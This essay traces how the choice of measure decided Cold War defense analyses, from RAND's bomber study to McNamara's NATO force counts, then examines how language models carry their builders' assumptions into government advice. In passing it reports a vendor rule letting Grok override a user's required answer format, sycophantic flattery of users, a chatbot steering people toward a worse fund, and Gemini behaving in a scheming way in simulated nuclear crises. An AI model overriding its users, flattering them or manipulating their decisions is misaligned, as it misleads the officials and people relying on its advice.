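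In 1966, a service that disliked the number of escort ships at least knew to argue with Enthoven. In the autumn of 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website then listed only Stanley and his principal deputy. An anonymous source told her that the Army colonel who had directed the Maven program was no longer in charge of it. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was.

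## How the choice of measure decides the answer

Analysts have to decide what to maximize, which unit to count, what kind of war to imagine and what to leave out, and they decide most of this before they calculate anything. A service can therefore have every figure the Secretary's staff has, find no errors in the arithmetic and still lose the argument. In the invented example of the transport aircraft and the cargo ships, changing the deadline reversed the ranking, although neither calculation contained a mistake.

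The scientists of the Second World War had an easier time because nobody disputed that the aim was to hit submarines, so they could rank the options by counting hits. British aircraft hunting German submarines dropped charges that exploded 100 feet down, because a crew that saw an aircraft coming had about two minutes to dive. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* recounts how the physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues noticed that a submarine at 100 feet was out of the pilot's sight, so he would almost certainly miss it. He had a real chance only against crews who saw him late and had reached about 25 feet. The command changed the setting to 25 feet and hit many more submarines.

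RAND hoped to do something similar for war as a whole. In 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who advised RAND, told a conference that the organization was interested in "military worth", a numerical index for comparing any weapon, tactic or strategy with its alternatives. RAND soon tried this on the Air Force's bombers, and the Air Force hated the result.

### RAND's first bomber study

Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, led a study of how the Air Force should attack the Soviet Union with atomic bombs. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, reports that Paxson's team covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. They finished just after the United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. They looked for the force that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and found that it was a huge fleet of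 cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War.

Such a fleet would lose a great many aircraft. The economist Spencer Banzhaf told Marketplace (2019) that the Air Force asked whether RAND had thought about the lives of the pilots and crews. The analysts said they had not, because they didn't know how to put a number on those lives.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the cheap fleet costs $2 billion and loses 500 aircraft with ten men in each, while a fleet of faster bombers does the same damage for $3 billion and loses 60 aircraft with six men in each. An analyst who counts only money chooses the cheap fleet because it saves $1 billion, even though 4,640 more airmen die. The ranking reverses if the analyst values each life at more than about $216,000. By leaving the crews out, RAND's analysts had in effect valued their lives at zero.

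They also treated money as the scarce resource. Hounshell points out that the country had very little fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. A planner with plenty of aircraft and few bombs would want the most damage per bomb, and might pay for a better bomber to make sure each bomb reached its target.

The assumption of a single strike also mattered, because it gave no extra value to a bomber that could fly more often. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, a RAND memorandum, quotes what General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, told senators about this. He said that bombers that refuel two or three times in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20, so the Air Force would need five or six times as many of them.

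Airmen also had a less noble reason to reject the study. Most of the officers who read it were pilots, and according to Hounshell they wanted RAND to recommend an aircraft that would far outperform anything then flying. It's hard to say now which objection mattered more to them, but the one about the crews was good regardless of what aircraft they wanted.

RAND's staff then spent years on what they called the specification problem, the question of what a study was maximizing and what it ought to maximize. After a second broad study, on air defense, also disappointed them in 1951, they gave up on a general theory of air war and turned to narrower questions. The most famous result was *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), a study of where to base the bombers. It counted the distance from each base to its targets and supplies, and also the bombers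 an enemy would shoot down or destroy on the ground. The analysts still had to choose a measure, but on a smaller question they could more easily see what it missed.

In 1968 Thomas Schelling proposed a way to put a dollar value on saving lives, by valuing small changes in the risk of death instead of any particular person's life. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, traces interest in the subject back to the RAND controversy and thinks that Schelling's approach only deepened the moral problems he had hoped to avoid. Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014) reports that the Department of Transportation was then using a figure of $9.1 million. At any value close to that, the cheap fleet in the example loses by a wide margin.

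### Assured destruction

McNamara's staff faced a harder version of the specification problem, because the purpose of American nuclear forces was to deter a Soviet attack, and nobody can measure deterrence. So the staff measured how much of the Soviet Union the United States could still destroy after a Soviet first strike. They called this ability *assured destruction*.

The State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a 1971 book by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, reports that defense officials decided it was enough to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry. The Systems Analysis staff then estimated how much damage different numbers of warheads would do. They counted warheads in one-megaton equivalents, a unit that puts bombs of different sizes on one scale. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

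| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second 100 | 6 points | 13 points |

One hundred warheads are more than enough to meet the industry test, since 59% is above the 50% threshold, but too few to meet the population test. Two hundred meet the population test if the threshold is 20%, but not if it is 25%.

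We can narrow this down because each additional warhead does less damage than the one before. If deaths rose in a straight line between the two estimates, they would reach 20% at about 183 warheads. The true curve rises faster at first and then levels off, so reaching 20% takes at most 183. Beyond 200 warheads, deaths rise by at most 6 points per hundred warheads, so the last 4 points up to 25% take at least 67 more, or 267 in all. The same table therefore supports a force of fewer than 100 delivered warheads, about 180, or more than 265, depending on which number in the standard one uses.

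The staff estimated that the first hundred warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and that the second hundred would kill about 15 million more. The second hundred would therefore add 40% as many deaths as the first, but only 22% as much industrial damage. An official arguing that more warheads were a waste would do better to show the industrial figures. In either case, the staff counted millions of deaths as a benefit to weigh against the cost of the missiles.

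These figures are all for warheads that reach their targets. The number to buy depends on how many survive a Soviet attack. In an invented example where half survive and 80% of those reach their targets, the country needs 500 warheads to deliver 200. If only a quarter survive, it needs 1,000. A small change in the assumed Soviet attack can therefore matter more than the dispute between 20 and 25%.

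McNamara set the standard, and Enthoven and Smith described it as the Secretary's judgment, accepted by the President, Congress and "apparently" the general public. On this account the analysts drew the curve and the Secretary chose the point on it, as Enthoven thought they should. But the curve probably influenced the choice. In a 1980s interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven called the answer to "How much is enough?" a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. A plot of targets destroyed against dollars spent eventually goes nearly flat, because the missiles have already hit everything worth hitting. Someone who looks at such a curve will want to stop where it flattens, whatever Soviet leaders fear. Nothing in the State Department's account shows that the percentages came from evidence about those leaders.

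The standard gave McNamara a reason to say no to the Air Force. A general who wanted more missiles now had to show how much destruction they would add, and on this curve they added little. But the standard wasn't an automatic ceiling. Enthoven recalled that McNamara approved an additional Minuteman missile factory, which he expected never to use, in case the Soviet force turned out larger than predicted. McNamara also had to keep to budgets, so we can't tell how many missiles he refused because of the standard alone.

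The B-70, a bomber that the Air Force wanted and McNamara's department canceled, shows the effect more clearly. General Curtis LeMay and his colleagues had spent their careers developing bombers that flew ever higher, faster and farther, and by those measures the B-70 was an excellent aircraft. Enthoven and his colleagues could accept that judgment and still oppose the bomber, because they drew on RAND's studies to ask how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. Bombers stood on a few bases that missiles could hit, while submarines and missiles in scattered concrete silos were much harder to destroy. The Air Force replied that a crew could take off on a warning and turn back if the warning proved false. Enthoven answered that crews *had* to take off on a warning because the aircraft was so vulnerable on the ground.

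### Counting American survivors instead

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general on the staff of the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, asked how many Americans would survive a Soviet attack and what it would cost to save more of them. His main measure was the share of the population that would survive, and his second was the share of manufacturing. His team compared fallout shelters, missile defenses, defenses against bombers, submarine hunting and attacks on Soviet missiles and bases. They shifted money among these until an extra dollar would save as much in any one of them as in another. Keeping 70% of Americans alive in one assumed attack would cost $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defense and $5.2 billion for shelters.

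This measure changed the value of the Air Force's missiles. For assured destruction, a warhead aimed at a Soviet missile silo was wasted, since it destroyed no factory and killed few people, but in Kent's calculation it might save an American city. Enthoven's staff had planned no warheads for the silos, because the United States would not strike first and would therefore be firing at empty silos. Kent's team found that one warhead per silo was worth having even if only a fifth of the silos still held a missile. Brown and Enthoven accepted this and raised the planning figure from zero to one per silo.

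An Air Force general on the study wanted two, and insisted that each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its silo, where Kent had assumed 60%. If the chance is p, the second warhead adds

p × (1 − p)

because it matters only when the first one fails. At 60% it adds 24 percentage points, and at 90% only 9. The general was defending the quality of his service's missile with a number that ruined his case for buying more of them.

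The choice between Kent's two measures also settled a dispute between programs. At high levels of spending, blast shelters in the largest cities would have saved at least as many lives per dollar as missile defense, but they would have saved no factories. Kent's team therefore left out the shelters in favor of missile defense, which protected both people and factories. Contractors for the government's civil defense agency kept challenging the decision, and they would have had the better argument if the team had counted only people.

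The exchange rate also affected the result. The study compared what the United States would have to spend to limit damage with what the Soviet Union would have to spend to inflict it. The published ratio for keeping 70% of Americans alive was 0.8, so defense looked slightly cheaper than attack. But the team had converted rubles to dollars at the official rate. When they assumed instead that a missile cost the Soviets about what it cost the Americans, the ratio rose to about 2. For 90% survival, it rose from 1.7 to about 6. With the same weapons and the same number of survivors, the United States would now probably lose a race it might have afforded at the official rate.

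McNamara saw the revised figures and, as Kent remembered it, concluded that the country should stay out of such a race and seek a treaty limiting defenses, since critics would point out that 70% survival still meant some 60 million dead. That year's draft memorandum to the President then no longer listed limiting damage among the stated objectives. Kent had set out to divide money among the ways of saving lives, but his study helped persuade McNamara to give up limiting damage as an objective. The Systems Analysis staff reached a similar conclusion about missile defense. According to the State Department's summary, they expected very many deaths on both sides whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52.

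### Divisions, men and firepower in Europe

The dispute over the armies in Europe was about which unit to count. Military planners compared NATO with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, by counting divisions. The Department of Defense's *NATO Strategy and Force Structure* (1966), one of McNamara's draft memoranda for the President, called this method deceptive. An American division in Europe, with its supporting units, had 41,000 men in peacetime, while a Soviet division in East Germany had fewer than 14,000.

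The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the Pact could use 36 divisions, with 570,000 to 630,000 men, for a surprise attack in central Europe. A reader who pictures American divisions, at 41,000 men each, would imagine nearly 1.5 million men. NATO had 668,000 men immediately available there, or 558,000 without the French, who were pulling out of NATO's military arrangements that year. The two sides were therefore about even, with NATO having between 89% and 117% as many men as the attackers.

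McNamara's staff counted men because manpower made up 70 to 80% of the cost of land forces and, according to the memorandum, manpower comparisons were a useful guide to what NATO could do without large budget increases. They had therefore chosen a measure that assumed the budget would not rise much. If NATO was already paying for as many soldiers as the Pact, it presumably needed to equip and position them better rather than hire many more.

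The staff compared aircraft in a similar way. Each side had about 4,000 in Europe, but NATO's cost about 20% more on average, and the staff argued that they were at least 20% more effective. That was plausible, because NATO's aircraft could carry much larger loads. But counting men and pricing aircraft both measure what a force costs, and an expensive force may still fight badly.

The result also depended on the day on which the forces were counted. NATO had slightly more men at the start of a crisis. If both sides mobilized at the same time, the Pact would have about 1.5 million men in central Europe after 30 days and NATO about 1.1 million, and NATO might not catch up until day 60. The memorandum included these figures but argued that a defender with prepared positions and more air power might hold out anyway.

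NATO looked considerably worse when the staff used an index of firepower. On the Joint Chiefs' index, NATO's ready forces equaled 20 to 24 American divisions. The previous year's memorandum had put the number needed to stop an all-out attack with little warning at about 35, and a recent study by the Chiefs put it at about 50. Reaching 50 would have cost the United States tens of billions of dollars over five years for land forces alone. McNamara objected that the index put many different weapons on one scale and that firepower is only part of what makes an army effective. His criticism was fair, but it applied equally to counting men.

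McNamara also chose which kinds of war to emphasize in planning. The memorandum distinguished four ways a war might start: a small clash that nobody intended, a crisis in which both sides mobilized, a surprise grab for limited territory, and an all-out invasion. NATO's forces were more than adequate for a small clash in most places. According to the memorandum, they might hold a line east of the Rhine against an all-out invasion without nuclear weapons, but only on assumptions that nobody could prove. McNamara thought an all-out invasion was the least likely of the four, since the Soviets would be risking nuclear war, and he recommended planning mainly for the others. A footnote recorded that the Joint Chiefs disagreed with this shift in emphasis. The Army needed many more divisions if the test was an invasion, but better divisions if it was the smaller conflicts.

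The division count helped officers who wanted a larger army. As Enthoven said in the American Heritage interview, some people think overestimating the enemy is a way to get more forces. The division count also helped people who wanted to rely on nuclear weapons or avoid spending more, because it made conventional defense look hopeless. The manpower count helped McNamara, who wanted a defense that didn't begin with nuclear weapons but also didn't want to pay for 50 divisions.

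"Parity" is therefore too strong a word for what the staff had shown. They admitted that they knew little about how well most Pact divisions were equipped, and that many of NATO's own were short of equipment or far from the positions they would have to defend. Enthoven said in the 1980s that NATO could match the Soviets in strength and effectiveness if it spent modestly more and wasted less, which implies that it did not match them already. The staff's real achievement was to establish that the division count, on which governments had been basing policy, was wrong by a factor of two or three.

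### What the numbers leave out, and what intuition leaves out

Schlesinger argued in 1967 that the method itself leads analysts toward certain answers. Analysts can usually express costs in money, but benefits come in several kinds with no common unit, and converting them to money takes a rather arbitrary judgment. Analysts therefore tend to leave out the benefits that are hard to measure. The comparison of costs and benefits becomes "primarily a crude cost comparison" that the cheapest option wins.

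He considered deliberate distortion a serious problem, but he thought a very large part of all bias came from honest conviction, and that hiring cleverer or more honest people would not remove it. He expected the danger to grow once the analysis became routine. He also conceded that governments waste money on vague or mistaken aims, and that this might be the bigger problem overall. But overspending on one program does not correct an analysis that undervalues another.

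The RAND bomber study fits Schlesinger's argument almost perfectly, since it left the crews out of its measure and ranked the cheapest fleet first. The nuclear case fits less well. McNamara's staff did stop where extra missiles would have added little benefit, but they also sped up production of the Polaris submarine and the Minuteman missile because they found they could estimate survival after an attack. Schlesinger's argument is about benefits that analysts have not yet found a way to measure, and sometimes they do find one.

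Schlesinger also raised a problem that better measurement would not solve. Some aims exclude each other, and an analyst who looks for the most efficient mix has already decided, without saying so, that they can be combined. Planners of public land, for example, liked to balance timber, recreation and other uses so that each yielded about the same benefit at the margin. But a wilderness that people have "improved" for other uses is no longer a wilderness, so someone has to decide whether to keep it before looking for the best mix. He also noticed that agencies tend to count whatever they have always produced. Professional foresters ran the Forest Service, and he was not surprised that people accused it of spending too much on growing trees and too little on visitors.

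Judging from the interview, Enthoven's answer to such criticism was that experts who trust their experience have assumptions too. When he later worked on health care, doctors reminded him of admirals, because both were highly trained and thought their work too important to weigh against money. He said that a man who has spent his life on bombers will probably think in terms of more bombers even after technology has changed. When the Navy's new missile submarine came along, the admiral and the general at the bargaining table were in charge of aircraft carriers and bombers, so nobody there argued for it. "Higher, faster and farther" was a measure of merit as much as assured destruction was, but the Air Force had never had to write it down and defend it.

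Enthoven was right that this is an advantage of analysis. Once the staff had written down how many men each side's divisions had, anyone with access to the paper could check the figures and argue about what followed from them. A general's feeling that the Soviets are overwhelming is much harder to check. But the advantage is smaller than it sounds, because analysts don't write everything down. Schlesinger (1967), in *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies*, argued that major military studies always contain unstated political and social assumptions. He thought a study could reasonably leave such matters out and deal with one part of a problem, and that the main trouble came when people moved from the study to a decision and treated the part as the whole. Even a stated assumption can escape notice, as when Kent's team published their ratios before realizing how the official exchange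 rate had affected them.

Officers and analysts each caught errors that the other had missed. Pilots saw at once that RAND had forgotten the crews, and economists showed that generals had been adding up divisions of different sizes. This is a reason to involve both groups and give each enough standing to be heard. The pilots had that standing because RAND worked for the Air Force, which could shelve the study. But when the Joint Chiefs objected to the war that McNamara had chosen to plan for, his staff put the objection in a footnote.

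## How language models carry their builders' assumptions

McNamara's staff wrote down which war he had chosen to plan for, so the Joint Chiefs could object to the choice. An official who asks a language model to compare two budget requests gets no such record of the choices that shaped the answer. People chose what text the model learned from, which answers to prefer in training and which documents it could search. They made these choices at different times and in different organizations, often without thinking of budgets.

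### Six places where a choice enters

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the vendor decides what goes into the collection and in which languages. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The same model judged people differently depending on the language, and models were more critical of the West when asked in Russian. The researchers did not try to identify the causes, because most vendors disclose too little about how they build their models.

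The vendor then fine-tunes the model. People, or other models, rate competing answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated highly. The vendor writes guidelines for the raters, who use their own judgment where the guidelines are vague. If raters comparing two summaries of a bill usually prefer the one with a single clear theme, the model will tend to find a single theme, although nobody at the vendor decided that bills have only one. An agency that buys the model normally sees neither the guidelines nor the ratings.

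The vendor also writes rules that the software adds to each conversation before the user's question. Some vendors publish these rules. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote one of xAI's rules for its model Grok. If a subjective political question forces a partisan answer or a particular format, Grok may ignore the restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". An agency that demands a yes-or-no answer on a contested program may therefore not get one. An agency that tests the public chat version of a model may also be testing the wrong product. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this version often has extra moderation or tuning, while governments mostly build on the underlying model.

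The agency makes the other three choices, the first of which is how to instruct the model. Tech Policy Press describes how staff reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities gave ChatGPT hundreds of project descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive", and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, so whoever wrote the question decided much of the result in advance.

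Background details in a question can change a chatbot's answer. Guides for officials sometimes advise them to tell the chatbot which minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, found that changing the minister's name could reverse the position a chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models with short biographies of the user. In the models that anyone can download, the user's stated ideology accounted for 12 to 37% of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained. No other attribute accounted for more than 2%. A minister who reads the finished memo usually does not see what the official told the chatbot, because the official has no reason to attach the prompt.

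Many agencies also connect the model to a collection of their own documents. Software searches the collection for passages that resemble the user's question and sends a few of them to the model with the question. The agency's administrators choose which documents to include. A reader may see which passages the answer cites, but not which documents were missing from the collection.

Finally, someone decides what form the answer must take, and the form can change the answer. *Framing the Narrative* put matching questions to models as multiple choice and as open text, and the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (r = 0.58). In 29% of cases they fell on opposite sides of the political scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine leading models on real Swiss referendums and on a voters' questionnaire that asks about policies in the abstract. The models looked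 progressive on the questionnaire and centrist on the referendums. An agency that asks for a one-word recommendation may therefore get different advice from the same model than one that asks for two pages of reasons.

### One question, two collections

An invented example shows how much the documents alone can change a model's answer. The department has $120 million for drones to resupply remote outposts. Drone A costs $2 million and carries 200 kilograms, while Drone B costs $4 million and carries 300. Each flies once a day. The money buys 60 of A, which could carry 12,000 kilograms a day, or 30 of B, which could carry 9,000. Two offices ask the same model, with the same instructions, which drone would deliver more.

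The first office estimates costs. Its collection holds contracts, prices and peacetime maintenance records, in which both drones completed 95% of their flights. The model uses that figure, calculates 11,400 kilograms for A and 8,550 for B, and recommends A. The second office belongs to the service that will fly the drones. Its collection includes a report on an exercise with radio jamming, in which A completed 40% of its flights and B completed 80%. Using those figures, the model calculates 4,800 kilograms for A and 7,200 for B, and recommends B.

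The answers differ because the software's search supplies a different completion rate to each office, without anyone having to decide whether to plan for peacetime or for jamming. An official who receives only the two recommendations may suspect an arithmetic mistake and find none. If she also has the two lists of sources, she can see that the offices disagree about one number, the completion rate. Drone A delivers more as long as it completes more than three-quarters as many flights as B. It completes just as many in peacetime but only half as many under jamming. She still has to judge how likely jamming is and whether the exercise was realistic, but those are the right questions to argue about. Either office could have discovered the disagreement by running the question again with the other's documents.

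### Six models score the same laws

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, changed the model but kept the question and the document the same, whereas the drone example kept the model the same. They collected 91 "model policies" on AI, mostly American laws, bills and executive orders that they and their experts considered representative. They wanted to measure how much each policy dealt with national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. After interviewing 24 specialists, they divided these dimensions into 31 items and weighted each one. Within safety and security, for instance, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protections for 10%. They acknowledge that other people could reasonably choose different weights.

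The researchers gave six commercial models the same definitions and instructions, followed by the text of a law. Each model scored every item from 0 ("not addressed") to 100 (a central focus with enforceable mandates). For comparison, the researchers built a calibrated rubric that doesn't use a chatbot's assessment. It splits a document into overlapping 200-word passages and turns each passage and each item's definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how close the best-matching passage comes to each definition.

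These are the scores for the AI provisions of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense law:

| | National security | Safety and security | Industrial policy | Civil and human rights | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated rubric | 60.2 | 52.7 | 56.4 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.8 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 20.8 | 7.5 |
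| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 59.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 38.8 | 33.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 18.8 | 10.0 |

All six models score national security highest. Grok and Claude give it nearly the same score, but Claude's score for safety is more than twice Grok's. A staffer who asked for the law's two main themes would get national security and safety from five of the models, but national security and industrial policy from Grok.

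*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão and colleagues, 2026), an article on the study, reports that Grok put more than 70% of its total weight on one dimension in nearly two-thirds of cases, and more than 80% in over a third. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognize that a policy had several goals. When the researchers tested the models on the Biden administration's rule on which countries could buy advanced AI technology, ChatGPT and Claude picked out its cybersecurity, compliance and audit provisions, while Grok treated it almost entirely as an export-control document.

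The paper prints complete scores for only five documents, and the contrast is weaker in these. The next table gives the percentage of each model's total score that came from its highest-scoring dimension, calculated from the printed scores.

| | EU Digital Markets Act | Order on AI exports | 2026 defense law | Colorado AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 46 | 39 | 59 | 60 |
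| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 63 | 36 | 55 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 56 | 35 | 62 | 63 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 56 | 49 | 55 | 66 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 58 | 58 | 47 | 68 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59 | 50 | 38 | 60 | 47 |

Grok exceeds 70% once, on SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models. Claude's scores are more concentrated than Grok's on the first two documents. The finding about Grok may well hold for the whole collection, but it doesn't follow from these five documents.

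The two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, scored differently. The article groups both with Grok as models that tended to give zero to dimensions they treated as irrelevant. The paper instead places Kimi with GPT and Claude among the models with broader scores, and its data support that. Of the 25 scores printed for each model, DeepSeek gave 12 zeros, Grok nine, Claude and Gemini five each, GPT four, and Kimi three.

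The differences among the commercial models are better evidence than their distance from the calibrated rubric. The rubric gives the Colorado AI Act, which is about discrimination by automated systems, 53.8 for antitrust, higher than the 50.3 it gives the EU's Digital Markets Act, which was written to curb the largest technology platforms. All six commercial models gave the Digital Markets Act at least 77.5 and the Colorado law zero, which seems correct. The rubric measures whether a document contains language close to a topic, and Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that such methods squeeze scores toward the middle. The prompt also cut off each law at 35,000 characters, so the commercial models saw only part of the longest ones, while the rubric covered them whole.

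The researchers also ran 883 more documents from American federal, state and local government, taken from a Georgetown University database. For these, the paper compares the rubric with only GPT-5.2 and Kimi. All three put similar proportions of documents into antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but they disagreed about the boundary between safety and national security. The researchers' definitions of both categories include cybersecurity, which partly explains the disagreement.

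None of this shows which choice made the models differ. All six had the same instructions, documents and form of answer, so the three choices an agency would make can't explain the differences. But the models differed in training data, fine-tuning, vendor's rules, size and settings, and a model can also score the same law differently on two runs. Carvão and colleagues think most of these causes probably contributed. Separating them would require training two versions of one model that differ in a single respect, which in practice only the vendor can do.

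### Political leanings and advice on war

If models carry their builders' assumptions, models from different companies should have different political leanings. Buyl and colleagues tested this indirectly, by having each model describe a political figure and then asking the same model, in a new conversation, how favorable the description was. Among American models answering in English, Google's were more favorable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's were more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's.

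Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-playing scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and had three other models score the values in the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Claude averaged 25, GPT 29 and Meta's Llama 39. xAI's Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that this was not statistically different from zero. The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5 rather than zero, which puts Claude about nine points left of balanced and Grok about 23 points right of it. OpenAI and Anthropic were close to xAI in the 2024 study but are far from it in this one. Both the models and the test had changed, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

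Other studies found that a model's origin had little effect on its political leaning. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used a German voter questionnaire, found that larger models leaned further left but that a model's origin made no significant difference. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) found no significant link between a developer's region and a model's orientation. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* found so much agreement between models on political topics that it called talk of "AI nationalism" premature.

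*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests models on foreign policy, which is closer to the Pentagon's work. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects an old border treaty and must either accept the border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers changed the countries' names to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias between countries, and they often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

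These results are weak evidence of a national or commercial interest. The larger Llama was not among the most escalatory models, although the same company built both Llama models. The milder advice to China came from American models as well as the Chinese one. A model might also absorb such a pattern from the way newspapers and scholars write about these countries, without anyone at the vendor wanting it. Most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer, so a model that escalates more is not necessarily a worse adviser, but it would still matter to a commander which model the department had bought.

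Newer models also differ. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, compared Claude's conduct to careful human management of escalation, GPT's to wishful thinking and Gemini's to Machiavellian scheming. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swapped the countries in otherwise identical accounts of a conflict and asked models to classify the action in legal terms, assess its severity and defend each side. Every model treated countries in real disputes less evenly than invented countries.

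The effect of a model's leaning on an agency's decisions matters more to the agency than whether the leaning serves the builder. A difference between two models isn't enough to show that a builder's interests caused the leaning. That would require evidence such as an instruction, a rating guideline or a pattern that reliably favors the company's own products or customers. Vendors' commercial interests are still real enough to deserve separate discussion.

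### Whether the advice changes people's judgments

An adviser's assumptions have no effect if the people it advises ignore it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caseworkers follow suggestions they believe come from a chatbot. The 125 participants worked at nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, helping poor families apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. One group worked without suggestions and got 49% right. The others saw a suggestion with each question, but the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

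Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised the caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, while those that were 53 to 73% accurate raised them by eight. On the questions that caseworkers did best on alone, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose suggestions were always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for those without help, but they could have scored 100% by copying. They evidently had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. An experienced official who reviews an AI adviser's work could have the same trouble.

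Military training may somewhat reduce overreliance on algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less likely to rely too much on the algorithm. However, they were volunteers from one course, and the researchers say they can't prove that the training made the difference. A cadet judging one target is also in a different position from an officer who has to approve hundreds.

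Knowing who owns an AI adviser may not protect officials from its influence. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale, even though they could have identified the better fund themselves. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. Officials may be harder to sway than these participants because they have colleagues to consult and more time to decide.

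Budget decisions usually have no right answer, which makes influence harder to detect. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which people divided public money after talking to a politically biased model. Their allocations moved toward the model's bias even when they had started with different preferences, and knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, reports a more reassuring result from 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered people and gave them extra arguments for what they already favored, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Chatbots evidently don't just harden existing opinions, but if an adviser moves people with different opinions toward one another, the position they move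 toward matters a great deal.

None of these experiments involved senior officials making real decisions, and it is hard to find out when officials use chatbots. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses them for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. When the group filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he does not use them "in his capacity as Digital Minister".

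### What one can rerun

McNamara's analysts also brought assumptions from their training, and most had never written them down either. An economist from RAND had learned to think in marginal costs, as a bomber pilot had learned to think in altitude and range. A language model is in one respect easier to examine than the economist or the pilot, because a researcher can ask it the same question again with only one detail changed.

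*The Prompt War* (2025) tests models on a decision to intervene militarily in another country. The scenario has seven variables, including the chance of victory and the expected number of military deaths. To see how much deaths affect the recommendation, a researcher can change "at least 10,000" to "at most 1,000" and leave the other variables alone. The study ran each version 100 times because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Framing the Narrative*, one model contradicted itself between runs in 17% of cases on one kind of question, and the others did so in fewer than 9%. Repeating a scenario this way would work less well with a human officer, who would remember his earlier answers.

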